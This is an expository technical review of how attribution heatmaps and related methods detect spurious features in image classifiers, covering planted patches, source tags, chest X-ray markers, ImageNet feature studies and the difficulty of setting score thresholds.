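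A network's measured reliance on a planted feature can depend on whether the experimenters add the feature or remove it. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained networks to recognise dogs, ships and cars in small photographs, with a coloured patch on between 0% and 100% of the dogs. As the proportion grew, the networks soon began to classify ships with the patch as dogs, but they still recognised dogs without it until nearly all the training dogs had one. Adding the patch would therefore have shown strong reliance in some networks where removing it would have shown little. The correct attribution score for the patch depends on which effect it is meant to estimate.

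### When the artefact is missing from the image

An ordinary heatmap can only mark places in the image being explained. Bacha and George illustrate this limitation with a network trained to tell sheep from cows. They put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep and left the test images unaltered. The network learned to look for the square and often misclassified sheep as cows when it was missing. Their Grad-CAM heatmap for one such mistake mainly highlights the sheep. A reader would probably conclude that the network had looked at the right part of the picture and misjudged it.

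They argue that this is to be expected, because the square that explains the mistake isn't in the test image. Their alternative searches the training images instead. For a test image and a training image, it computes the gradients of the loss $\mathcal L$ with respect to the network's parameters $\theta$, and compares their directions:

$$S=\cos\bigl(\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(\text{training image}),\;\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(\text{test image})\bigr)$$

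A small training step on the first image would also reduce the loss on the second if $S$ is strongly positive, and increase it if $S$ is strongly negative. The gradient of $S$ with respect to the training image's pixels gives a heatmap of the parts that made the image influential. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the heatmaps highlighted the square.

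In their experiment with dogs and ships, they looked at the top 10% of pixels in these training heatmaps. When more of the training dogs had a patch, a larger share of those pixels lay inside it. This is promising, although it rests on five test images for each proportion of dogs with a patch. The method also requires someone to look at the training images and judge whether a feature is relevant. That is harder for a pasture behind a cow, which isn't obviously out of place the way a red square in a field is.

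Grad-CAM can highlight the place where an artefact would appear even when the image lacks it. *Introduction to Computer Vision* describes a small network trained to distinguish cats from cars, using a training set in which every car image had a white 5-by-5-pixel marker in the top left corner. The network classified 98% of test images correctly when the cars had the marker and 63% when they did not. The peak of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell within the marker's 25 pixels for all marked images, and within the same empty corner for 92% of the images without a marker. For the plain gradient, the figures were 96% and 56%. When the network was trained without the marker, neither method produced peaks there, even for test images that contained one.

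Zhou and colleagues give a reason why attribution might be high in an empty corner. If one class always has a mark and the other never does, a missing mark is evidence for the other class, and the network can legitimately use it. They therefore count attribution as correct anywhere the artefact could have appeared. In their tests, the methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence. They suggest that the networks detect the mark and default to the other class when it is missing. LIME has a further disadvantage because it can hide an existing watermark but can't add a missing one.

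The white marker always appeared in the same place, and the network was small and trained from scratch, whereas Bacha and George started from a larger network already trained to recognise objects. Either the marker's fixed position or the difference between the networks might explain why one heatmap highlighted the empty corner and the other the sheep. Even a correct peak could be hard to use, because someone who sees a bright spot on an empty patch of sky has to guess that the network was responding to the absence of something.

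### Whether heatmaps help people notice the problem

In practice, a person usually looks at the heatmap and decides what to do about the network. The best-known evidence that this works comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who deliberately trained a bad classifier that relied on snow to tell wolves from huskies. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had each taken a course in machine learning. The classifier got two of the ten wrong, a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME explanations of the same predictions.

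| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the task favoured the explanations. Snow is easy to see and name, and nearly half of the students had thought of it without help. The same people answered twice, so some may have improved just by looking at the pictures again. The students also never saw a reliable classifier, so the study can't show whether similar explanations would have made them distrust one.

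Adebayo and colleagues ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants assessed networks that classified dog breeds, some normal and some trained on data with spurious signals, by rating how likely they were to recommend each for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The experimenters told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals but not the other.

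Participants saw the predictions either alone or with one of three explanations: a SmoothGrad heatmap, a concept score, or a list of the training images that most influenced the prediction. A concept score measures how strongly a class responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal network, uninformed | Normal network, informed | Spurious network, uninformed | Spurious network, informed |
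|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept score | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

All three explanations lowered uninformed participants' median rating of the spurious network from 4 to 3. The change was statistically significant, but 3 is the middle of the scale, not a clear rejection. Participants who saw the influential training images also gave the normal network a median rating of 3, so these images seem to have made people more cautious without helping them tell the two networks apart.

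Knowing about the artefact in advance made a difference only with the concept score, where the median for the spurious network fell from 3 to 2. This was the only case in which participants rejected the spurious network, and the only significant effect on its ratings among informed participants. With heatmaps, the median was 3 with or without the warning. The concept score benefits most from a warning because someone has to name the concept before the score can be computed.

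Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps were ineffective, which is perhaps slightly too harsh. In both groups, the median rating from people with heatmaps was 4 for the normal network and 3 for the spurious one, so the heatmaps may have helped somewhat, though medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show how much. But moving a typical user from 4 ("probably") to 3 ("not sure") would not be enough to keep a faulty network out of a hospital.

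Participants in the two studies also answered different questions. Ribeiro and colleagues asked the students how the classifier worked, which encourages people to look for a pattern, and then checked whether they mentioned the snow. Participants in the larger study rated the network, so someone could have noticed something odd about the heatmaps and still given it a 3.

Other studies that Adebayo and colleagues cite also found modest benefits. In a 2020 study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, heatmaps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but did little to help them predict its output for new images. A large 2021 study by Nguyen and colleagues found that heatmaps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

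Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test an attribution method before anyone relies on its heatmaps. The developers would train a network that is certain to use a known artefact, then check that the method highlights it. This would reveal a method that misses blurs or faint marks, but the test covers only the artefacts that the developers thought to plant.

Adebayo and colleagues give similar advice for a network that is already trained. To confirm that the network relies on a visible artefact, an engineer should choose images that contain the artefact and compute the heatmap for the class the artefact is supposed to indicate. An engineer who knows enough to do this for a hospital tag could also measure the network's spurious score directly.

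## Spurious features found in classifiers trained on real images

An engineer who suspects that a classifier relies on a hospital tag can test for it directly. In a real dataset, the spurious features aren't known in advance, but heatmaps have sometimes revealed candidates. In the best-documented cases, a researcher saw high scores on a region unrelated to the label, then edited the image to check whether the classifier relied on that region.

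### A source tag on horse photographs

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a deep network with a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises an image by the statistics of its small patches. They tested both on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs, and both had excellent test accuracy on classes such as "horse" and "car".

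The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, whose scores add up to the classifier's output. On a photograph of a horse, the deep network's scores were highest on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's were highest in the lower left corner, where a tag gave the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and researchers had used the dataset for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

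Two edits confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, as the heatmap had suggested. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly weakened this classifier's prediction but barely changed the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

Attribution scores for the same classifier were also high on horses and riders in other photographs, so the scores alone would not have identified the tag as the problem. A person had to recognise that the tag was text and not part of the horse.

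Lapuschkin and colleagues also built SpRAy, a tool that computes the heatmaps for a whole class and groups similar ones by spectral clustering. For "horse", the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps fell into four groups: horses with riders, tags on upright photographs, tags on wide photographs, and hurdles with other riding equipment. A person still has to decide which groups are spurious, but can review a few groups instead of thousands of heatmaps.

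The grouping also showed that the deep network had learned to use padding at the edges of images as a sign of an aeroplane. The network accepts only square images, so software had padded the others, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. People had earlier looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

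### Markers on chest X-rays

In 2020, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 accurately in chest radiographs. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a network the same way. Their 408 positive radiographs came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, while all 112,120 negatives came from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore also separated positive from negative radiographs.

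The network did well on new images from the sources it was trained on but lost half its predictive performance on radiographs from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Simpler models lost as much, and so did a network trained on the Valencia images and tested on the original sources. The drop suggested a shortcut but did not show what it was.

DeGrave and colleagues used Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline images instead of one. Their baselines were COVID-negative radiographs from the training data, so the scores show which pixels make the output for an image differ from the output for a typical negative. High scores sometimes fell on the lungs, as they should, but they also fell on the image edges, the diaphragm and the laterality markers, which are letters that label the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between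 the two sources of radiographs.

They then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative radiograph. The log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplies the negative image's odds by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. By their reported p-values, no random swap lowered the positive image's output as much, and only four raised the negative image's output more. The test used only one pair of radiographs, but the control makes it unlikely that swapping an arbitrary patch would have had the same effect.

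The shoulders were another possible spurious feature, because they appeared higher in the positive images. Moving the shoulders of a negative radiograph to the top corners raised the log odds by 6.57, again more than almost all random patches did.

DeGrave and colleagues justify their choice of method partly with a proof that methods of this kind give importance only to important pixels. That guarantee is narrower than it sounds, given the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues on what such scores can reveal. Their finding does not depend on this guarantee, because they measured reliance separately with the swaps.

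Some shortcuts have no location that a heatmap could highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks, called shortcut detectives, that each respond to one property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can distinguish positive from negative radiographs, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely used public collection, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This method tests the data, so it can't show whether a particular classifier uses either shortcut.

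### Labelling the features inside an ImageNet network

The horse and X-ray studies each investigated a few classes. Singla and Feizi wanted to cover much of ImageNet with little human labour, and built Salient ImageNet in these steps:

1. They took a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, because the internal units of such networks often respond to patterns that people can name. Its second-to-last layer has 2,048 units.
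2. For each class $i$, they ranked the units by average contribution, $\bar r_j(i)\,w_{ij}$, where $\bar r_j(i)$ is the average activation of unit $j$ on images that the network assigns to the class, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight from that unit to the class score. They kept the top five units for each of 232 classes, which gave 1,160 pairs of unit and class.
3. Five crowd workers judged each pair. They saw the five images that activated the unit most, heatmaps of where it responded, and versions of the images altered to amplify the pattern. A pair counted as spurious if most workers placed the pattern in the background or on a separate object.
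4. For each pair, the team then collected the 65 images of the class with the highest activations and used the heatmaps as masks. In a check on the spurious features, workers agreed in 152 of 160 cases that the strongest and weakest of the 65 images showed the same pattern.

The result is 52,521 images with masks for core or spurious regions. The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features spurious, spread over 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five features were spurious.

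These counts directly test the idea behind tau. The ranking in step 2 is an attribution score, and it is exact for the last layer because the class score is the sum of these contributions plus a constant. All 1,160 features had high scores, but 86% of them were core, so a rule that flagged them all as spurious would usually be wrong. Raising the cut-off wouldn't help, since spurious features were more common at ranks four and five than higher up. The workers' labels separated spurious features from core ones, after the attribution scores had narrowed the search to a manageable size.

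Singla and Feizi measured reliance by adding noise to the masked regions and recording the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50. They used noise rather than black patches because the network's training images did not contain such patches. The drake class from the introduction was an extreme case, since its accuracy depends mostly on the water. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy at least 20% more than noise on some core feature. That criterion is lenient, because a class meets it if just one of its core features is unimportant.

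The network recognised every triumphal arch and every ostrich in ordinary photographs, so its accuracy on them did not reveal its reliance on spurious features. When strong noise covered the spurious regions, it still recognised about 40% of the arches but almost none of the ostriches.

Across all classes, adding noise to spurious regions reduced the accuracy of four ordinary networks about as much as adding noise to core regions did. Singla and Feizi conclude that the networks don't distinguish between the two. But mild noise is a weak intervention. A lake with noise added still looks like a lake, and the noise would hardly affect a network that uses the lake's average colour.

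Noise tests can reveal reliance on spurious features that heatmaps do not show. In noise tests on RIVAL10, Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks rely less on the object than standard networks do, although their cleaner gradient maps suggest that they rely on it more.

### Photographs that show only the spurious feature

Neuhaus and colleagues call a feature harmful if it makes the classifier predict a class when no object of that class is in the picture. They object that noise tests do not show whether a feature is harmful, so they searched for photographs that would.

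They also started from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but analysed combinations of units instead of single ones. Let $\phi(x)$ be the activations of the second-to-last layer and $w_k$ the weights for class $k$. They multiply the two entry by entry to get $\psi_k(x)=w_k\odot\phi(x)$, then run a principal component analysis on the training images of the class. This finds directions $v_l$ along which the images differ most from their average $\bar\psi_k$. The class score splits exactly into one contribution per direction:

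$$f_k(x)=\text{constant}+\sum_l \alpha_l(x),\qquad \alpha_l(x)=s_l\,c_l(x)$$

Here $c_l(x)$ is the image's position along $v_l$, measured from the class average, and $s_l$ is the sum of the entries of $v_l$.

For each of the top 128 directions, they altered a plain grey image to make $\alpha_l$ as large as possible. They kept the ten images per class that the network assigned to that class most confidently. For example, if an image for "hummingbird" showed a bird feeder and no bird, the feeder alone could probably make the network predict "hummingbird". A researcher examined these images together with training photographs and heatmaps, which took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the findings, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

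To confirm the spurious features, Neuhaus and colleagues ranked nine million photographs from another collection by $\alpha_l$ and looked for pictures with the feature but without the object. The clearest example is graffiti, which is a spurious feature for "freight car". Among the 625 highest-ranked photographs, 179 showed no freight car, yet four different networks all labelled them "freight car". The photographs were unedited, so a grey patch or pasted tag cannot explain the result. Some pictures of bees on a feeder were labelled "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

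The Spurious ImageNet dataset contains, for each of 100 classes, 75 photographs that show only a spurious feature and not the class itself. For each class, a network's AUC is the probability that it gives a higher class probability to a photograph of the class than to a photograph with only the spurious feature. An AUC of 1 means that the feature never misleads the network. The table gives the average AUC over the 100 classes.

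| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 57.4 | 0.630 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.2 | 0.851 |
| ResNet-101 | 82.8 | 0.748 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 82.0 | 0.783 |
| ViT-B (a vision transformer) | 81.1 | 0.850 |
| ViT-B, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 86.0 | 0.917 |

The first row partly reflects how the team chose the photographs. Each one had to fool at least two of four networks, including the adversarially trained ResNet-50. The list of features also came from that ResNet-50. The other networks in the table were not used to choose the photographs, so comparisons among them are fairer.

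Two thorough searches of the same dataset, Salient ImageNet and Spurious ImageNet, found noticeably different spurious features. Salient ImageNet reported none for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, including "freight car" and "hummingbird". One likely reason is that Salient ImageNet ranks units by their *average* contribution. A feeder is clearly visible in only about 15% of the hummingbird photographs, so it adds little to the average, even though it can determine the label when it is present. A threshold on average scores would miss it for the same reason.

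After people have labelled the components, Neuhaus and colleagues subtract the positive contributions of the spurious ones from the class score, without retraining the classifier. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50, this correction raised the mean AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. For the ordinary ResNet-50, to which they had to transfer the components, the AUC rose only from 0.851 to 0.860.

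### Removing one patch at a time

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence of tokens. An ordinary image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 tokens. Since the sequence can have any length, a researcher can leave out a patch instead of covering it with grey, which avoids giving the network an unnatural picture.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, score each patch by how much the probability of the correct class falls when they remove that patch. Using the bounding boxes that people have drawn around the objects in ImageNet, they then divide the highest score outside the box by the highest score inside it. A ratio above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the box. A second version uses average scores instead.

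They tested three networks with the same architecture. One was trained on labelled images in the usual way, and the other two were first trained on unlabelled images, one with DINO and the other with MAE. After excluding images that the box nearly filled, they compared the networks on the 26,317 validation images that all three classified correctly.

| Ratio of outside to inside | Labels only | DINO | MAE |
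|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores, all images | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Highest scores, boxes of 1–40 patches | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Highest scores, boxes of 121–160 patches | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Average scores, all images | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Average scores, boxes of 1–40 patches | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Average scores, boxes of 121–160 patches | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

Kang and colleagues prefer the version that uses the highest scores and consider it better at detecting spurious features around small objects. But box size alone affects this ratio. If all 196 scores were random, the highest would lie outside a 20-patch box 90% of the time, and outside a 140-patch box only 29% of the time. The version that uses average scores doesn't have this bias and changes in the opposite direction as the boxes get larger. The higher ratios for small objects are therefore weak evidence of greater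 reliance on the background.

Some of the highest ratios can also be explained without spurious features. "Space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" were the top three classes for every network. A ping-pong ball may fill a single patch, so a network has to use the table and the players. Photographs labelled "space bar" look almost the same as those labelled "typewriter keyboard", but the box surrounds only the bar. In other images the influential patches covered a watermark, which is more convincing evidence of a spurious feature. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the ratio against known spurious features.

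Scoring patches by removing them one at a time also tends to give small artefacts higher scores than large features. For the network trained only on labels, removing the most influential patch lowered the probability of the correct class by just 0.06 on average. If a network relies on a lake that covers 80 patches, each patch of water may score close to zero because the other 79 remain. A watermark in one or two patches can score higher because at most one other patch still shows it.

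### Combining reliance with co-occurrence

All the methods described so far need a person to judge what belongs to the object, by inspecting heatmaps, labelling features or drawing boxes. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, try to replace that judgement with statistics. They train a second model, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce part of a vision transformer's computation. Only a few of the transcoder's units are active at a time, and many respond to a recognisable concept, such as wheels or graffiti.

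The transcoder's weights give a number for how strongly one concept promotes another, which serves as the measure of reliance. The added information is how often the concept occurs in images of the class, which the team takes from three datasets to reduce the bias of any single one. The two quantities then sort the concepts:

| | Rarely occurs with the class | Often occurs with the class |
|---|---|---|
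| **Large weight** | spurious | "causal" |
| **Small weight** | not classified | not discriminative |

For an ImageNet transformer, the spurious cell contained graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", the same features that Neuhaus and colleagues found with human labels. This agreement is encouraging, but the paper shows it for only these two classes and doesn't report how often the sorting is correct.

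The method would probably misclassify features in the duck photographs. Most photographs of ducks contain water, so water would have both a large weight and a high co-occurrence in a network that relies on it, and the table would classify the lake as "causal". If few photographs show a duck in flight and the network has learned to recognise open wings, the table would classify the wings as spurious, although they are a core feature. The method detects cues that a network overuses relative to how common they are, such as graffiti. It would probably miss the spurious features a network is most likely to learn, because those almost always accompany the object.

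Chen and colleagues warn that the raw weights between concepts that rarely occur together can be large merely because many concepts share the same internal channels. They therefore multiply each weight by how often the two concepts are active together. In a test on 50 classes, switching off the ten concepts with the largest adjusted weights lowered the accuracy of CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, from 60% to 22%, while using the raw weights lowered it only to 48%. The adjusted weights clearly measure something that the network uses. But shared channels can also produce the pattern taken to indicate a spurious concept, a large weight with low co-occurrence, and the paper doesn't measure how many of the supposed spurious concepts are artefacts of this kind.

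Their other experiment uses the Waterbirds dataset to remove a spurious feature rather than discover one. They traced the active concepts in training images with water backgrounds and with land backgrounds, kept the concepts common to both, and switched off the rest. Accuracy on waterbirds pictured on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds pictured on land fell from 98% to 95%. Switching off the same number of random concepts lowered the waterbird accuracy to 22%, so the choice of concepts mattered. Making that choice required knowing each training image's background, and this information is missing when the spurious features are unknown. The paper also omits results for the two groups of birds pictured on water, where losing useful background cues might lower accuracy.

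### Whether a ResNet-50 can judge relevance

The LIME rule gets its added information from a second network, a ResNet-50 whose attributions serve as a guide to relevance. The ImageNet studies measured how far an ordinary ResNet-50 can be trusted on this question, at least for ImageNet photographs. (The rule's own experiments used the much smaller CIFAR images, for which no comparable measurements of spurious features are available here.)

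The ResNet-50 that Singla and Feizi tested depended more on the water than on the bird when classifying drakes. If used as a reference model, it would support attributions to the lake and might not support attributions to the duck's head. On Spurious ImageNet, a ResNet-50 has a mean AUC of 0.851, so in about 15% of comparisons it gives a higher class score to a picture with only the spurious feature than to one that shows the class object. Most networks trained only on ImageNet do no better, and ResNet-101, which is larger and slightly more accurate, does much worse.

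Wang and colleagues also chose their reference model because they consider it more interpretable. However, readable heatmaps don't guarantee that a model uses sound features. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 has the lowest AUC in the table, although adversarially trained networks usually give the clearest heatmaps.

The rule exempts any shortcut that both networks share, and such shortcuts are common. Four networks of different designs misclassified the graffiti pictures, and Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the features come mainly from the training set rather than any one network. The three transformers that Kang and colleagues compared also had the same top three classes.

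Disagreement doesn't prove that a patch is spurious either, because equally accurate networks can depend on different parts of the same image. The transformers in that comparison had the same architecture and all classified the same 26,317 images correctly. But the highest score outside the box averaged 35% of the highest score inside it for DINO and 68% for MAE.

The horse photographs are the best case for a reference model, because the deep network did not use the tag and comparing it with the Fisher vector classifier would have exposed the shortcut. But for aeroplanes, the deep network relied partly on the padding. If another classifier recognised aeroplanes by their tails and the deep network gave the tails little weight, the comparison would wrongly flag the tails as spurious. Nobody could have known from the horse photographs that the deep network would be an unreliable reference for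 aeroplanes.

The check's accuracy depends on how often the reference model relies on spurious features and how often it ignores core ones. Salient ImageNet has 1,160 high-scoring features, of which 160 are spurious and 1,000 are core. Suppose the reference model relies on half of the spurious features and ignores 20% of the core ones (both rates are invented). The check then flags 80 spurious features and 200 core ones, so only 29% of its flags are correct, and it misses the other 80 spurious features. If the reference model ignored just 5% of the core features, 62% of the flags would be correct, but the check would still miss the same 80 spurious features. No study covered here has measured these two rates for the ResNet-50 in the LIME rule.

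A reference model with broader training should share fewer shortcuts. ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, has separate classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, so a network trained on it is trained to distinguish a feeder from a hummingbird. The transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k had a mean AUC of 0.917, against 0.850 for the version trained only on ImageNet. The improvement comes from additional human labels, but classes such as "flagpole" and "bookshop" remained strongly affected.

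Training the reference model on images from other places isn't a complete solution either. DeGrave and colleagues found the difference in patient position between positive and negative radiographs in both of their datasets, one from Valencia and the other mostly from an American hospital. A reference model trained in Valencia could therefore support a high score on the shoulders, where radiologists don't normally look for COVID-19.

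## Why the thresholds are hard to set

The LIME rule treats a patch that scores above tau as a suspect. Researchers in weakly supervised object localisation use the same kind of map, but they treat whatever scores above tau as the object. They train a classifier on labelled photographs that don't mark where the objects are, then use its scores to draw a box around the object. Both practices need a threshold that separates core features from background, and localisation researchers have published detailed measurements of how well such a threshold works.

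Most of their methods build on class activation mapping (CAM), the predecessor of Grad-CAM. It applies to networks whose class score is an average over positions in the image:

$$S_c=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} f_c(X_{ij})$$

Here $X_{ij}$ is the patch of the image around position $(i,j)$, $f_c$ is its score for class $c$, and the map has $H$ by $W$ positions. To locate the object, the method rescales the map, keeps every position that scores at least $\tau$, and draws the tightest box around the largest connected area.

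### When no threshold can separate object from background

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, proved that sometimes no tau works, even for a method with perfect information. They describe each patch by its cue, such as "duck's head", "feet" or "water", and let its score be the true probability that a photograph containing the cue has the label. By their Lemma 3.1, a tau that keeps every object cue and rejects every background cue exists if and only if

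$$\frac{P(\text{label}\mid\text{object cue})}{P(\text{label}\mid\text{background cue})}\ge 1$$

for every such pair of cues. The proof is short. If the weakest object cue scores higher than the strongest background cue, tau can lie between them. If some background cue scores higher than some object cue, any tau low enough to keep the object cue keeps the background cue too.

Their example is a duck on water. Suppose that 95% of head patches in a collection come from photographs labelled "duck", along with 80% of water patches and 60% of patches showing webbed feet. (The numbers are invented. They describe a whole collection, whereas the scores in the earlier duck example describe one classifier's response to one photograph.)

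| Tau | Kept as the object | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.60 | head, water, feet | includes the water |
| above 0.60, up to 0.80 | head, water | includes the water, loses the feet |
| above 0.80, up to 0.95 | head | loses the feet |

Whether a rule flags scores above tau or below it, no single threshold can isolate the water, because the head scores higher than the water and the feet score lower. A band from 0.70 to 0.90 would isolate it, but only someone who already knew the water's score could choose that band.

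Taken literally, the example can't occur in the setting that Choe and colleagues define, where an image has the label whenever at least one patch shows the object. A patch that certainly shows a duck's foot then comes from a duck photograph with probability 1, and no background cue can score higher. The example works only if patches are too small or blurred to distinguish a duck's foot from a goose's, which is a mild requirement for real photographs.

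An extended version of the work, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), breaks the ratio into two factors:

$$\frac{P(\text{duck}\mid\text{feet})}{P(\text{duck}\mid\text{water})}=\frac{P(\text{feet}\mid\text{duck})}{P(\text{water}\mid\text{duck})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{water})}{P(\text{feet})}$$

The first factor is small because photographs of ducks show far more lake than feet. Adding duck photographs with visible feet would raise it, and adding photographs of water without ducks would raise the second factor. Suppose the collection has 10,000 water patches, 8,000 of them in duck photographs. Adding photographs of empty lakes with another 6,000 water patches lowers water's probability from 0.80 to 0.50, and any tau between 0.50 and 0.60 then works. But whoever adds these photographs must already regard water as background, which is the same kind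 of outside knowledge used to choose between shape and colour in the digit images.

### What a fixed tau did to localisation research

The original CAM method kept every position that scored at least 20% of the map's maximum, and 20% became the usual threshold. A later method used 15%. For another method, researchers chose the threshold by "observing a few qualitative results", and some researchers tuned their thresholds on the test images.

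These choices affected which methods appeared to work best. CAM tends to highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a duck's face. Several successors spread the scores over more of the object, for instance by hiding parts of the training images. At the same tau, a flatter map produces a larger box, which can look like better localisation. In one duck photograph from Choe and colleagues, two successors gave the bird's body more weight than CAM did, but the boxes were about equally good when each map used its best tau.

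Published localisation accuracy had risen from 49.4% to 62.3% on a standard set of bird photographs, and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet. Choe and colleagues retrained CAM and five successors with three network designs on three datasets. They tuned all six methods on the same small set of images with known object locations for each dataset, then scored each method at its best threshold, tau. CAM averaged 63.8%, the best successor 0.2 points more and the worst 1.1 points less.

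Tau accounts for only part of the lost progress. Earlier papers also differed in their training settings and in how much location data they used, and in their accuracy figures, a correct box counted as a failure if the predicted label was wrong. The extended version used a stricter measure and evaluated each network at the end of training instead of at its best point. All five successors then averaged 0.5 to 3.7 points below CAM.

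Choe and colleagues also report that the best threshold, tau, differed greatly between datasets and network designs. Score maps had sharper peaks on one dataset than on the others, and one method produced flatter maps than the rest. A tau of 0.2 therefore selects a small part of the image in some maps and most of it in others.

### Estimating tau without object boxes

Choe and colleagues chose the best tau using boxes that people had drawn on the test images. This is a fair way to compare methods, but it isn't available to someone who is using a method. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) replace the human boxes with automatic ones. They have existing software propose object boxes for validation images that have only class labels, and choose the network and tau that agree best with these boxes. They then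 apply that single tau to the test images.

They tried three sources of boxes. Selective Search merges superpixels by fixed rules and needs no training. CLIP, the network trained on captioned images, produces a map for the class name, from which they took a box. A region proposal network (RPN), trained on boxes that people drew for other datasets, finds objects of any kind. Selective Search and the RPN propose many boxes per image, so they kept only those that contain the peak of a trained classifier's CAM. If several remained, they used the classifier's response to choose among them.

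The table gives CAM's localisation accuracy, which is the percentage of test images where the predicted box overlaps the true one by at least half.

| Source of validation boxes | Birds, tau from test boxes | Birds, tau from validation boxes | ImageNet, tau from test boxes | ImageNet, tau from validation boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4 | 69.2 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| RPN | 70.4 | 68.9 | 63.6 | 62.9 |
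| CLIP | 69.8 | 68.0 | 64.0 | 63.9 |
| Selective Search | 61.2 | 22.8 | 63.6 | 45.9 |

The protocol works almost as well with boxes from the RPN or CLIP as with human boxes. In the last row, the result on the birds falls from 61.2% to 22.8%. This fall comes from the threshold tau, because within a row the same validation boxes select the network for both columns of a dataset. The Selective Search boxes were poor, and on the birds they overlapped the true boxes by only 40% on average, compared with 71% for the RPN boxes.

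The protocol needs no new annotation, but its better versions depend on the boxes and captions that people had already made, which were used to train the RPN and CLIP. It is also least reliable where a classifier uses the background. On about 12% of the ImageNet validation images, the peak of the classifier's map fell outside the object. In such cases, keeping only boxes that contain the peak favours a box around the wrong thing. If a duck classifier's map peaks on the lake, Murtaza and colleagues' filter may discard the box around the duck.

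Localisation researchers can judge a value of tau by how well it reproduces the object's box. The LIME rule has no comparable target, and Wang and colleagues give no procedure for choosing its thresholds.

### Why a value from one network doesn't fit another

Wang and colleagues also leave the units of their thresholds unclear, because the classifier's output is a probability in their training loss and a raw score in their theory. The two scales can rank features in opposite orders. Suppose that uncovering the head in one duck photograph raises the raw score from 2 to 8, an effect of 6, and uncovering the water in another raises it from −1 to 1, an effect of 2. After the logistic function turns the scores into probabilities, the head's effect is 0.12 and the water's is 0.46. A tau of 3 on raw scores flags only the head and a tau of 0.3 on probabilities flags only the water, so no conversion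 factor can make the two thresholds equivalent.

Even two networks that both output raw scores may need different thresholds. Multiplying all of a network's raw scores by 2 doesn't change any predicted label, but it doubles the gradients and LIME scores and quadruples their variances. Scaling alone could therefore push a network over all three thresholds.

Epsilon also depends on how the software stores the image. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and the gradient at one pixel is 0.002, rescaling the values to run from 0 to 1 raises the gradient to 0.51. Whether the pixel passes with epsilon at 0.1 therefore depends on the format. Enlarging a CIFAR photograph from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224 has a similar effect, because 49 pixels then share the gradient that belonged to one.

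The right value of tau depends on the number of superpixels. Suppose the lake contributes 0.52 in total, and its parts contribute equally and independently. The lake scores 0.52 as a single superpixel, but each part scores 0.13 if it is split into four and 0.026 if it is split into twenty. With tau at 0.1, the finest division puts every part of the lake below the threshold, while a duck's head that still fits into one superpixel stays above it.

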